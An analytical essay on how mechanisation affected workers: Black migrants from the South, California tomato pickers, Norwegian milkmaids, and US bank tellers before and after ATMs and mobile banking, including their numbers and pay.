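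Neither census asked about earnings, so Collins and Wanamaker estimated them from each man's industry, region and employment status. For example, if construction workers averaged $1,200 in 1928, and southern-born Black men in northern construction earned 70 percent of the industry's average in the 1940 census, a migrant who worked in construction would count as earning $840. As a check, they estimated earnings again from what Black men in each occupation earned in 1960. By both methods, the migrants' estimated real earnings were roughly double those of the men who stayed. If they had not adjusted for higher prices in the North, they would have estimated that migrants earned about 140 percent more.

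This comparison would exaggerate the gain from moving if more capable men were more likely to leave. The migrants already had somewhat better jobs in 1910, with estimated pay 10 to 15 percent higher, but the difference was less than 3 percent among men of similar background from the same county. Collins and Wanamaker also compared 403 brothers to remove the influence of a shared family and home, and the estimated gain from moving hardly changed. Among men who were already working in 1910, the migrants' estimated real earnings rose 88 percent by 1930 relative to those of the stayers.

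They also calculated how large any hidden differences would have to be to explain the whole gain. In one version, the estimated gain in logarithms was 0.671 after they controlled for everything they could observe about a man's background, only 0.013 lower than without those controls. Hidden differences would therefore have to matter about 52 times as much as the observed ones (0.671 / 0.013). This is not conclusive, because a boy's home county and whether his parents owned their house are poor guides to his ambition or health. The comparisons of brothers and of the same man at two dates are more persuasive, though brothers can differ in ambition too.

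The earnings estimates are a bigger weakness. They assign the same pay to every southern-born Black man in the same kind of job, region and employment status, so they would not show whether the migrants were unusually good at their jobs. To limit this problem, Collins and Wanamaker replaced the regional pay gap among Black workers with the gap among white workers in the same jobs. The gain was still about 80 percent as large. Because more migrants were out of work, counting unemployed men as earning nothing lowered the gain by 10 to 16 percent.

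The Black men who left the South almost certainly earned much more than they would have if they had stayed. By Collins and Wanamaker's estimate, Black men's average earnings rose from 44 to 47 percent of white men's between 1910 and 1930, and would have fallen to 42 or 43 percent without the migration. The migrants also gained political rights and often running water, but much of the work was drudgery, and later research suggests that moving may have harmed their health in the long run.

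However, these men are an imperfect guide to people who lost farm work. Of the migrants who were already adults in 1910, only about a third had moved from farming into non-farm labour, and almost as many had been non-farm labourers before they left. Most had also left because northern employers wanted them, at least two decades before the mechanical cotton picker went on sale.

### Those who stayed or left late

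Comparing people who left with those who stayed measures the gain from moving, not the cost of losing farm work. Suppose a sharecropper makes $500 a year. Machines cut what he can earn on the land to $300, so he takes a city job that is worth $450 to him after higher living costs. He now earns 50 percent more than the neighbour who stayed, but 10 percent less than he would have if the machines had never come. Collins and Wanamaker's method would measure only the 50 percent gain.

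People who left later may also have gained less. Collins and Wanamaker mention sociological research by Eichenlaub, Tolnay and Alexander that questions whether later migrants gained much at all. They also cite the economist Leah Boustan's estimate that migration between 1940 and 1970 lowered Black workers' wages in the North by 7 percent, because newcomers competed for the same jobs as earlier arrivals. After 1964, migration did little to narrow the gap between Black and white incomes. A family displaced by a mechanical cotton picker in 1958 therefore probably entered a worse job market than the men who left in 1917.

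Collins and Wanamaker (2015), in *The Great Migration in Black and White*, found that distance deterred Black men more than white men when they chose where to move, and that Black men responded more to demand for labour. In the earlier sample, the men who stayed had started about 70 miles further from the main northern cities. They were also slightly less likely to be able to read or to live in a house their family owned. One possible reason is that the poorest could not afford to move. A sharecropper who ended the season owing his landlord money had no savings for train tickets and several weeks without work.

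Two thirds of the men who had farmed in 1910 and stayed in the South were still farming in 1930. A man who was 30 in 1910 was 53 when the government began paying landlords to take land out of cotton, and 68 when mechanical pickers went into commercial production. If he lost his tenancy in the 1930s, he had few alternatives, because southern factories hired few Black workers and northern ones were laying people off. The departure of others may have helped the men who stayed, since fewer workers competed for southern jobs. Collins and Wanamaker expect that it raised Black wages in the South but know of no estimate of how much.

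Losing part of a year's work can be as damaging as losing a job, but hourly wages do not show it. A picker who works 40 hours a week for 30 weeks at $1.50 an hour earns $1,800. If machines take over one of the crops and leave 20 weeks of work, the picker earns $1,200, a third less, at the same hourly wage. William Metzler, an agricultural economist at Berkeley quoted in Science for the People, reported that mechanisation shortened the working year of farm workers in California, and that relying on welfare had become part of the annual routine for many farm families. The magazine campaigned against the machines, but Metzler's observation is a good reason to judge the effects of displacement by annual earnings rather than hourly wages.

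### The tomato harvester and compensation

California's tomato pickers had little time to adjust to mechanical harvesting. Machines harvested 0.5 percent of the state's crop in 1961, 20 percent in 1965, 70 percent in 1966 and nearly all of it by 1970, according to *Contradictory Impacts*, an article from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. Early machines carried twelve workers to sort the fruit, but the agricultural economics magazine Choices (2012) reports that harvesting with them took only 2.9 hours of labour per ton, 60 percent less than picking by hand.

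Schmitz and Seckler estimated the gross social return on the harvester's research and development at around 1,000 percent, or about ten dollars for every dollar spent. This figure does not subtract the pickers' lost wages, which Schmitz and Seckler thought the benefits could easily have covered.

Those wage losses are much harder to estimate than the return on the research. The labour figures imply that hand picking took about 7.3 hours per ton, of which the machine eliminated 4.4. Martin (2024), in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines*, reports that a union contract raised the pay of table-grape harvesters from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour in 1966. If tomato pickers earned something in that range, they lost between $5.40 and $7.60 in pay on each ton, or $5.4 million to $7.6 million for every million tons. Their total loss of earnings would have been smaller, because some pickers found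 other work.

That difference can determine whether compensation is affordable. Suppose picking a ton by hand costs $10 in wages, while picking it by machine costs $4 in wages and $2 to run the machine. Each ton becomes $4 cheaper to harvest, but the pickers lose $6 in wages. The table applies this to a harvest of a million tons and a machine that cost $400,000 to develop, so the gross return is 1,000 percent in every row.

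| Share of lost pay replaced by other jobs | Pickers' loss | Left after full compensation | Return on research after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | −$2 million | −500% |
| Half | $3 million | $1 million | 250% |
| Three quarters | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | 625% |

If the pickers find no other work, growers' savings on wages cannot cover the pickers' losses, however high the gross return, because part of the savings pays for the machine. Schmitz and Seckler's favourable result therefore probably depends on pickers replacing much of their lost pay, or on benefits other than lower wage costs, such as a larger crop.

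A change is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. It is a Pareto improvement only if nobody actually ends up worse off. In the table's second row, a $3 million payment to the pickers makes the change a Pareto improvement. Without the payment, total income still rises, but growers and tomato buyers are $4 million better off while the pickers are $3 million worse off.

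According to Schmitz and Seckler, the tomato harvester's gains were large enough to compensate those who lost by it (the Kaldor–Hicks test), but nobody paid the pickers anything. They concluded that the country needed policies to share the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly. A levy of a few dollars a ton could have raised the money, but someone would also have had to work out whom to pay. Growers had relied heavily on braceros, who lost their jobs when their programme ended, and it is hard to say how many of them would have kept picking without the harvester.

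Other workers gained from the machine. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* notes that it increased demand for labour in tomato processing plants, but considers its overall effect on the farm labour market unknown. Even if the canneries created as many jobs as the fields lost, they may have hired people other than the pickers. When opponents sued the University of California in 1979, machines had been picking nearly the entire crop for nine years.

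Retraining workers before they lose their jobs could be another form of compensation. According to Martin, a three-volume study for the Department of Labor predicted around 1970 that most efforts to mechanise fruit and vegetable harvests would succeed, and that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. Researchers urged the government to prepare farm workers for other jobs. The prediction was badly wrong. Guest workers alone still fill hundreds of thousands of seasonal jobs on American farms. A retraining programme based on the prediction would have prepared many people for job losses that never happened, though the training might still have raised their earnings.

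### Norwegian milkmaids

Norwegian dairy farms provide a better test of how displacement affects people. Young unmarried women usually did the milking there by hand. One person could milk seven or eight cows an hour by hand and about 30 with machines in a well-equipped milking parlour. Norway lifted import restrictions on farm equipment in 1951, and the number of milking machines rose from 6,357 to 39,924 over the decade. A machine cost roughly as much as a female farm servant's annual pay. Between 1948 and 1961, the number of women in hired farm work fell by 80 percent.

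Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 380,000 women from rural municipalities who were aged 16 to 25 at some point between 1930 and 1970. They measured each woman's exposure to milking machines instead of simply comparing women who left farming with women who stayed. Exposure is the number of dairy cows per farm in her home municipality in 1929, multiplied by the number of milking machines per farm when she was young. With 25 machines per 100 farms, exposure is 4 × 0.25 = 1 for a woman from a municipality with four cows per farm, and 0.5 for a woman from one with two.

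They then compared women born at different times in the same municipality, while allowing for changes that affected everyone born in the same year. This method comes much closer than Collins and Wanamaker's to estimating what would have happened without the machines. It relies on the assumption that women's lives in dairy areas would otherwise have changed as they did elsewhere. Census records from 1900 and 1910 support this assumption, because women from areas where adoption was later high were no more likely than others to leave farming or move to a city in those years.

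At first the women lost income. Yearly tax records begin in 1967, so Ager and colleagues could trace the early years only for women who turned 16 in 1970. Over the first three years, those from municipalities with above-median exposure had incomes 26 to 36 percent lower than those from the other municipalities. The gap had closed after ten years, and after twenty the women from the more exposed municipalities earned about 25 percent more.

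The early percentages are easy to misread because Ager and colleagues took the logarithm of income plus one krone, which keeps women with no income in the calculation. On that scale, going from 10,000 kroner to nothing counts as a fall of 9.2. In the more exposed places, the share of women with no income rose by 3 percentage points, which by itself would lower the average logarithm by 0.28, equivalent to a fall in income of about 24 percent. Most of the measured loss could therefore come from a few women with no income, some of whom were still at school.

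The version published in 2026 uses income ranks, which don't have this problem, and it also shows an early loss. The American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026) summarises the result as a fall of 4 to 13 percentile ranks in the first five years for each additional machine per farm. Rural municipalities averaged only seven machines per 100 farms over the whole period, so one more machine per farm is a very large difference in exposure. For 20 extra machines per 100 farms, the fall would be about 1 to 3 ranks. The reversal began around the fifteenth year, when these women were about 31.

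In the long run, the full sample of women did better too. For a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure, women were 2 percentage points less likely to work in farming later, 0.8 points more likely to have moved to a city and 0.5 points more likely to have finished upper secondary school. In middle age, they ranked nearly one percentile higher in the income distribution. If the whole income gain had gone to the two women in every hundred who were no longer in farming, each would have had to climb almost 50 percentiles. More likely, the machines also changed the lives of women who would have stopped milking when they married, some of whom stayed longer at school or took paid work in middle age.

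The women who moved to cities probably account for most of the gain. Many went to towns with colleges, and the machines had a stronger effect on migration from places without one. In a University of Mannheim press release (2024), Ager concluded that policymakers and employers should help workers adapt to technological change in good time. Norway's circumstances certainly helped, since the economy was growing by about 4 percent a year after the war and the expanding public services needed teachers and childcare workers.

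Men did not gain in the same way. Ager and colleagues ran a similar analysis for tractors, which replaced the work of both sexes. Tractors moved men out of farming but did not raise their incomes. Men may have lost slightly, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Women's income rank rose where tractors spread. Ager and colleagues argue that young women had been worse matched to rural work than men, so they had more to gain from leaving it. The milking machine is thus a doubtful precedent for American field hands, many of whom were older men with families and little schooling.

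### The next generation

Ager and colleagues also followed the women's children. For the same rise in exposure, the children were 0.3 percentage points more likely to finish upper secondary school, and their gain in income rank was about a quarter of their mothers'. By contrast, most research finds that parents' job loss harms their children. The Norwegian mothers were young and mostly childless when the machines arrived, so many had recovered before their children were old enough to be affected, but a sharecropper with five children at home did not have that time.

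Age also complicates the American evidence. Many of the men whom Collins and Wanamaker followed were children in 1910, so their success partly shows how the sons of farm families did when they moved. Their fathers were often over 40 and so were not in the sample. The sons' higher earnings did not make up for their fathers' lost income unless the sons sent money home.

There are no comparable earnings records for the groups that had the most to lose. No linked study described here follows the sharecroppers whom landlords evicted in the 1930s, the cotton pickers whom machines replaced in the 1950s, or the women in either group. Nor does any follow California's tomato pickers, including the braceros who went back to Mexico. Even in Norway, the yearly tax records cover the women who lost milking work in the 1950s only from 1967, when the worst years were probably over.

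## Whether ATMs preserved bank tellers' jobs

Farm machines clearly displaced some people, though few researchers tracked what happened to them afterwards. It is less clear that ATMs displaced any bank tellers, because the number of tellers rose while ATMs spread and fell only later. Bessen credits the ATM itself with preserving tellers' jobs.

### What the machines did and when they spread

ATMs dispense cash and take deposits, which were among tellers' most common tasks, but plenty of other work remained. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a guide to the occupation last updated in August 2026, still lists cashing cheques, preparing money orders, exchanging foreign currency and answering customers' questions about their accounts.

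Chemical Bank installed one of the first American cash machines in Rockville Centre, New York, in 1969. Early models broke down often and customers distrusted them, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ATM is Dead. Long Live the ATM!* In 1977 some banks were still handing out coupons for hamburgers and ice cream with their ATM cards. The country had 60,000 machines in 1985 and 352,000 in 2002, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). The total passed 100,000 in about 1990 according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), or in about 1995 according to Autor. Either way, most of the growth came in the decade or so before 2002.

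In the 1990s independent companies began putting ATMs outside banks, in places like corner shops and cruise ships. A machine in a corner shop saves customers a trip to the teller, but it doesn't make any branch cheaper to run, so the total number of ATMs is a poor measure of how much the machines changed bank branches.

Most of the growth in teller jobs happened before ATMs were common. In *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, Lewis (2026) reports that the United States had just under 300,000 tellers in 1970, so reaching Autor's figure of 500,000 by 1980 took growth of about 5 percent a year. Over the next thirty years, growth averaged only 0.3 percent a year. In a brief for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2016), Autor notes that tellers' share of all American jobs fell after 1980. If ATMs had reduced hiring without causing mass layoffs, growth would have slowed in this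 way. But growth of 5 percent a year was unlikely to last even without ATMs, and Bessen attributes part of the earlier surge in bank employment to deregulation.

### Bessen's arithmetic

Bessen's claim that cheaper branches led banks to open more of them rests on two figures. Between 1988 and 2004, Bessen writes, the number of tellers needed in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives

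(13 / 20) × 1.43 = 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93.

On these figures alone, urban branches had about 7 percent fewer tellers in total at the end of the period. The number of branches would have had to increase by 54 percent to keep the number of tellers constant. The figures support Bessen's modest claim that teller jobs did not disappear, but not his later statement that demand for branches was elastic. Even if ATMs were responsible for every new branch, the figures imply a demand elasticity of only about 0.83 in the one-occupation model.

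The figures Bessen gives for tellers also include other employees. They match those in Hannan and Hanweck (2008), *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve working paper, where the fall from 20 to 13 is in employees of all kinds, including managers and loan officers. Knowable Magazine also wrote "employees" when it retold Bessen's account. Hannan and Hanweck call their calculation rough. They had only counts of bank offices by size band, such as 10 to 19 employees, and they left out offices with more than 100. Their figures don't show how much of the fall was in tellers.

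The 43 percent figure covers a slightly longer period, 1988 to 2006, and only commercial banks. Savings associations, which took deposits mainly to finance home loans, lost many branches in those years, and commercial banks bought or replaced many of those branches. Hannan and Hanweck found that the number of urban branches for both kinds of institution combined increased by only 13 percent.

Savings associations had smaller branches, with about 13 employees in 1988 and 12 in 2004. The second row of the table assumes that commercial banks ran two thirds of urban branches in 1988.

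| Urban branches, 1988 to 2004–06 | Employees per branch | Number of branches | Total branch staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks only | 20 to 13 | +43% | −7% |
| Commercial banks and savings associations | 17.7 to 12.8 | +13% | −18% |

If commercial banks' share was between a half and three quarters, total staff fell by 13 to 20 percent. So branch employment probably fell substantially in the branch figures that people cite to show that ATMs preserved jobs.

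Tellers may have done better than other branch staff. The Fortune writer Ellen Florian, quoted in the blog post *Banking Sector Business Model* (2004), gave figures of 484,000 tellers and 58,000 branches for 1985, and 539,000 tellers and 75,000 branches for 2004. Tellers per branch fell from 8.3 to 7.2, but the number of branches grew by 29 percent and the number of tellers by 11 percent. Bessen describes the same pattern, with a much larger fall in tellers per branch. However, the 29 percent increase suggests that the branch figures cover only commercial banks, while the teller figures should also include tellers at savings associations and credit unions.

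The rise in tellers is also small compared with the differences between sources. Econlife gives 500,000 tellers for 1985, which is 16,000 more than Florian does, and 527,000 for 2002. If Econlife's 1985 figure were too low by 16,000, more than half of its increase would disappear. *Moths to the Flame*, a book about computing, claims that American banks shed almost 180,000 tellers, over a third of the total, between 1983 and 1993. It gives no source, and banks would have had to hire nearly all of them back to reach Econlife's figure for 2002. The safest conclusion is that the number of tellers changed little between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s.

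### Why banks opened more branches

Bessen's account depends on ATMs having led banks to open the new branches. But Smithsonian magazine lists postponing or avoiding new branches among the reasons American banks bought ATMs.

State limits on branching gave banks another reason to install ATMs, because in the 1980s the courts held that an ATM did not count as a branch. A bank that could not legally open an office across town could put a machine there instead. ATMs could therefore replace branches as well as make them cheaper, so the net effect could have been more branches or fewer.

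States removed these limits gradually. Many first legalised branching in the 1930s, and a second wave of reform began in the 1970s, according to the Cato Institute's *Branching Out*. By then about 70 percent of bank offices already belonged to a branch network. In 1994 the federal Riegle–Neal Act opened the way for banks to branch across state lines. The rules could make a large difference. In Illinois, which had been unusually restrictive, the number of banking offices rose by about 66 percent between 1994 and 2006, while commercial bank offices nationwide rose by 27 percent.

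Hannan and Hanweck estimated the effect of deregulation on the number of bank branches, using 318 urban and about 1,900 rural markets from 1988 to 2004. They looked at how each market changed over time, after removing the changes common to all markets in a given year. When a state allowed unrestricted statewide branching, the number of branches rose by about 10 percent in urban markets and 5 percent in rural ones. Markets where a few banks held most of the deposits had fewer branches, and those with worse traffic had more, presumably because customers wanted a bank closer to home.

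Population and income had large effects too. In urban markets, 10 percent more people meant about 7 percent more branches, and 10 percent more income per person meant about 6 percent more. The American population grew by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005, and total real disposable income by 66 percent, so income per person rose by about 37 percent. Applying the urban estimates to these national figures gives

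1.21^0.70 × 1.37^0.60 ≈ 1.38.

Growth in population and income alone would then have produced about 38 percent more urban branches, almost three times the actual increase of 13 percent. The 38 percent is only a rough guide, because estimates from differences between local markets may not apply to the whole country. Even so, the gap means we need to explain why banks opened so few branches, rather than why they opened so many. ATMs may have held them back, as may the collapse of many savings associations.

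Hannan and Hanweck could not test the effect of ATMs because they had no measure of the technology and their method removes anything that affected every market at the same time. They did find that branches shrank most in the markets where their number grew fastest, which fits Bessen's account. If each branch needs fewer staff, banks may profit from opening more. But new branches may be smaller, as those in supermarkets were, and Hannan and Hanweck do not claim that either change caused the other.

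The timing doesn't settle whether ATMs preserved tellers' jobs either. *Occupational employment in commercial banking, 1987-90* (Kuster, 1993) describes mergers, deregulation, bank failures and automation all happening within a few years. Branch openings slowed from 1990 to 1993, after the worst of the failures, and picked up in 1994, the year of the Riegle–Neal Act and close to the start of the fastest growth in ATMs.

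No study appears to isolate ATMs' effect on tellers' jobs by comparing banks or places that adopted the machines early with those that adopted them late. Bessen relies on national totals, and Hunter and colleagues' comparison of two banks is too small to provide an estimate. The evidence that deregulation and growing demand produced new branches is therefore much better than the evidence that ATMs did. ATMs probably help explain why each branch needed fewer people. Without the extra branches, tellers would have lost jobs much earlier, but it is unproven that ATMs led banks to open them.

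### The decline and the iPhone

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, the OEWS, counted 526,750 tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The number rose 15 percent to 607,960 in the May 2007 edition, although most of the country's ATMs were already in place by 2002. It then fell to 544,150 in the May 2011 edition and 340,820 in May 2023.

Bessen wrote in 2016 that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2 percent a year since 2000. In FRED's *Employed full time*, which comes from the government's household survey, full-time teller employment grew at almost exactly that rate between 2000 and 2010, but by 2016 it was 14 percent below its 2000 level. The two series are not identical, but the teller example was already out of date when many people began citing it as evidence that jobs can survive automation.

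In *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026), the writer David Oks offers a different explanation for what happened to these jobs. He begins with an interview in which Vice President J. D. Vance said that technology makes workers more productive more often than it replaces them. Oks argues that automating tasks is not enough to replace labour. ATMs did some of a teller's tasks, but customers still had reasons to visit the branch. With mobile banking, they no longer needed the visit or the teller. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019) explains that a 2003 federal law, the Check 21 Act, made it possible to deposit a cheque by phone.

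The first years of the decline don't fit this account well. Of the 267,000 jobs lost between May 2007 and May 2023, about 64,000, or 24 percent, had gone by May 2011. Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, and few customers can have stopped using branches because of it by May 2011. The financial crisis of 2008 is a more likely cause of the early losses, since it caused some banks to fail and forced others to cut costs.

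The crisis could also have reduced branch numbers for longer by lowering interest rates. Banks open branches to attract deposits, which they lend or invest, and deposits are worth less when returns are low. Hannan and Hanweck found that a 10 percent fall in a bank's rate of return was associated with about 3 percent fewer urban branches. If low interest rates after 2008 cut that return by a third, their estimate would imply about 12 percent fewer branches even without smartphones.

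Teller jobs and bank branches did not at first fall together, as they should have if phones removed jobs by emptying branches until banks closed them. Brookings reports that the country had slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007. Over the same decade, the number of full-time tellers in the household survey fell by about a third, using the average for 2016 to 2018 because the yearly figures are erratic. Brookings' count may leave out savings associations, as Bessen's did, in which case total branches could have fallen somewhat, but closures can hardly explain the loss of a third of full-time tellers.

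Branch closures mattered more later. Adams and Sherlund report in *Where's the Branch?*, a Federal Reserve study, that the number of branches fell by 19 percent between 2014 and 2024. Over the same decade, the number of tellers fell by 38 percent, from 397,607 to 248,195, according to Data USA's *Tellers*, which uses Census Bureau data on households. These figures imply that the average number of tellers per branch fell by about 23 percent. So closures account for a little under half of the decline in tellers, and reduced staffing in the remaining branches accounts for the rest.

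Mobile banking could have caused some of the fall in tellers per branch, because a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. But it was not the only cause, as other machines were still taking over tellers' work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline in branches and visits to online banking, including mobile cheque deposits. It separately expects video kiosks and "enhanced ATMs" to reduce the number of tellers per branch, as people once expected the original ATMs to do. A video kiosk lets a teller in one place serve customers at several branches, and an enhanced ATM can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit money.

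*The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) comes closest to a test across places. It covers branch openings and closings from 2001 to 2023. Closings were more common in areas where customers used digital banking more and were quicker to move their money for a better interest rate, and this pattern was strongest among large banks. This supports Oks, but openings were also more common in those areas, so digital customers seem to have increased branch turnover as well as closures. The data also cover branches, not tellers, so they can't show how many jobs mobile banking removed.

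Mergers explain some closures too. The number of American banks fell by nearly half between 2000 and 2020, and ABA Banking Journal (2021), a trade magazine for bankers, reported that buyers kept most of the branches they acquired but closed overlapping ones. Adams and Sherlund found that almost a fifth of branches closed but the average distance to the nearest one rose by no more than 0.28 miles, so many of the closed branches must have had another nearby. Phones may have added to the effect of overlap, since a bank with two offices on the same street has more reason to close one when fewer people come in.

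The largest single drop in the household survey came during the pandemic, when the number of full-time tellers fell from 225,000 in 2020 to 173,000 in 2021. The pandemic gave customers who had avoided mobile banking a good reason to try it, and the number of full-time tellers has not returned to its earlier level.

Oks is probably right that mobile banking removed more teller jobs after 2010 than the original ATM ever did, but his title overstates the contrast. The decline began with a financial crisis, and more than half of the later losses came from staffing cuts in branches that stayed open. Newer ATMs also contributed to those cuts.

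### How many tellers there are now

Published counts of bank tellers seem to contradict each other. The household survey shows 332,000 tellers in 2010 and 164,000 in 2022, while the official figure for 2025 is 339,200. Comparing the official figure with the survey's would misleadingly suggest that teller employment barely changed between 2010 and 2025, or that it doubled between 2022 and 2025.

The household figures cover only full-time employees, while the official figure covers all teller jobs. For 2010, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the total at 560,000 and the share of tellers working part-time at about 27 percent, which implies about 409,000 full-time tellers. Part-time work therefore accounts for about 151,000 of the 228,000 difference between the two counts in 2010, and leaves about 77,000 unexplained.

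Some of the remaining gap probably exists because employers and households report different things. Employers report jobs, so a person who works for two banks counts twice. Households describe their own work, and tellers' work has come to overlap with that of other bank staff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by 2008 banks were training tellers to spot customers who might buy other services, and many were cross-training them as customer service representatives. An employer might report such a person as a teller while she tells a survey interviewer that she works in customer service.

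This blurring may have increased. In 2023 the household survey counted less than half as many full-time tellers as the employer survey's total, although the bureau says that most tellers work full-time. The household survey also interviews relatively few tellers, so its figures fluctuate. Its 15 percent rise in full-time tellers between 2017 and 2018 is more likely to be sampling error than a real increase.

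| Series | What it counts | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey (OEWS) | Jobs | 607,960 (2007) | 340,820 (2023) | −44% |
| Official totals used for projections | Jobs | 560,000 (2010) | 339,200 (2025) | −39% |
| Household survey | Full-time employees | 332,000 (2010) | 183,000 (2025) | −45% |
| Census household data (Data USA) | People | 397,607 (2014) | 248,195 (2024) | −38% |

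The four series give different numbers of tellers, but all show a fall of roughly 40 percent. Lewis's figure of a 15 percent fall between 2022 and 2023 alone fits none of them. The household count fell from 164,000 to 163,000 that year, so Lewis may have mistaken a ten-year projection for a one-year change.

The choice of series matters more for the popular claim that the United States has more tellers today than before the ATM. The 1970 figure is just under 300,000. The official count of 339,200 is at least 13 percent higher than that, while the Census household figure of 248,195 is about 17 percent lower. The household survey's 183,000 is lower still, but it isn't comparable because it leaves out part-time tellers. The 1970 figure probably comes from the census of households. If so, the Census household figure is the better match and the popular claim is false. Total American employment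 has roughly doubled since 1970, so tellers are a much smaller share of the workforce by any of these counts.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that teller jobs will fall by another 13 percent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035. That would bring even the official count back to about its 1970 level. The decline would average 1.4 percent a year, less than half the rate since 2010. Banks would still have about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation.

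The Bureau of Labor Statistics' earlier forecast is a reason for caution. In 2012 the bureau expected teller jobs to grow by 1 percent between 2010 and 2020. It had identified the main forces, slower branch growth and fewer visits to the teller window because of online and mobile banking, but it greatly underestimated their effect.

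## What happened to bank tellers' pay

In 2000 the median full-time teller earned $355 a week, 62 percent of the median for all full-time workers. In 2025 the median full-time teller earned $827, or 69 percent. After inflation, tellers' pay rose by about a quarter. More than half of that increase came after 2019, by which time banks had long since installed their ATMs and had been cutting teller jobs for a decade.

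### The record since 2000

FRED publishes the household survey's median weekly pay for full-time tellers and for all full-time workers. The table shows these figures in 2025 dollars, adjusted with the main CPI and rounded to the nearest $5. By that index, a dollar in 2000 bought as much as $1.87 did in 2025.

| Year | Tellers | Tellers, 2025 dollars | All workers | All workers, 2025 dollars | Tellers' relative wage | Three-year average of the relative wage |
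|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $355 | $665 | $576 | $1,075 | 62% | 63% (2000–02) |
| 2010 | $487 | $720 | $747 | $1,105 | 65% | 65% (2009–11) |
| 2019 | $575 | $725 | $917 | $1,155 | 63% | 65% (2017–19) |
| 2025 | $827 | $825 | $1,204 | $1,205 | 69% | 66% (2023–25) |

The PCE index would put tellers' real gain since 2000 at around 35 percent instead of 25.

Pay figures for single years are unreliable because the household survey includes few tellers. Tellers' median pay fell from $584 in 2018 to $575 in 2019, while the median for all workers rose by 3.5 percent. In 2025 the tellers' median rose by 8 percent. Three-year averages show tellers' pay rising by only about 1 percentage point relative to the median for all workers, whereas comparing 2019 alone with 2025 alone shows a rise of 6 points.

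Tellers' pay is much closer to other workers' pay in the employer survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives their median annual wage in May 2025 as $43,030, which is 84 percent of the $50,980 median for all occupations. The household survey's figure for tellers is almost the same, at $827 a week, or $43,004 over 52 weeks. The gap is smaller in the employer survey because its median for all occupations includes part-time jobs, many of them poorly paid, while the household median excludes them. Tellers earn little by either measure. The best-paid tenth earn $49,680 or more, so about nine tellers in ten earn less than the median for all occupations.

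### The ATM years

Two federal surveys recorded what banks paid before most ATMs existed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Wage Survey* (1975) covers 28 metropolitan areas in late 1973, and its *Industry Wage Survey* (1981) covers 28 in February 1980. In both surveys, the largest group of tellers was "commercial-savings tellers", who cashed cheques, took deposits and paid out withdrawals.

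| Date | Weekly pay | In 2025 dollars | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1973 | $99 (Hartford) to $132 (New York) | $700 to $935 | City averages |
| February 1980 | $145 (St. Louis) to $186 (Seattle) | $590 to $760 | City averages |
| 2000 | $355 | $665 | National median |

Tellers' real pay fell by between 16 and 19 percent from 1973 to 1980, judging by the two ends of the range. ATMs can't be the reason, since the country still had few of them. Prices rose by about 74 percent between the surveys, and wages across the finance industry didn't keep up. From December 1976 to February 1980, average earnings in finance rose by 28 percent and prices by 36 percent. Tellers' real pay would probably still have fallen, but by less, if adjusted with the retroactive CPI.

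The 1980 and 2000 figures can be compared only roughly, because the earlier survey gives averages for big cities and covers only banks with at least 20 employees, while the later figure is a median that includes tellers in small towns and at credit unions. In 1980 the median full-time worker earned $262 a week, according to FRED, so the city averages for tellers ranged from 55 to 71 percent of the national median. The 2000 figure, 62 percent, is near the middle of that range.

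So these sources cannot establish whether tellers' relative pay rose or fell slightly during the two decades when banks installed most of their ATMs. A large change is unlikely. If ATMs had turned tellers into well-paid advisers by 2000, or had made their skills worthless, their relative wage should have ended up outside the 1980 range.

The years from 2000 to 2010 are the most favourable to the optimists. Tellers' real pay rose by 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for all full-time workers, and the number of tellers kept growing through 2007. But almost all of the pay gain came between 2000 and 2002, when the tellers' median rose from $665 to $710 in 2025 dollars. By 2010 it had risen only about $10 more. This pattern does not look like the gradual effect of a change in tellers' work, and part of the early jump may be sampling error.

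### Did harder work bring better pay?

Bessen and Autor both expected the work that cash machines didn't do to become more valuable to banks. Tellers would benefit only if banks also gave them that work and paid them for it.

Tellers' work had also broadened earlier, according to the 1973 survey. As banks opened small branches, they needed tellers who could handle many kinds of transaction. The number of these "all-round tellers" grew by nearly 70 percent between 1969 and 1973, while the number of specialised savings and commercial tellers fell. In 1980, city averages for all-round tellers ranged from $149 to $185 a week, almost the same as for commercial-savings tellers. All-round tellers seem to have earned nothing extra for their more varied work, although handling a variety of deposits is different from being skilled at selling.

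Banks did pay for selling, but the pay often went to employees who were not tellers. In the late 1990s Larry Hunter, the lead researcher of the two-bank study, was also studying 200 branches of one bank. He told Wharton Magazine that the branches did best when selling and telling were separate jobs. The sales staff needed to like money and worked on an incentive plan. Tellers needed to "feel like part of a family", and Hunter thought incentive pay mattered less for people outside sales. He also thought it had become much harder for a teller to rise to the top of a bank.

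That division persists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' current guide, tellers may recommend a loan or a certificate of deposit, but they refer interested customers to other staff. In May 2014 the median teller in retail banking earned $12.44 an hour, while clerks who opened new accounts earned $16.33, according to NELP's *A $15 Minimum Wage for Bank Workers* (2015).

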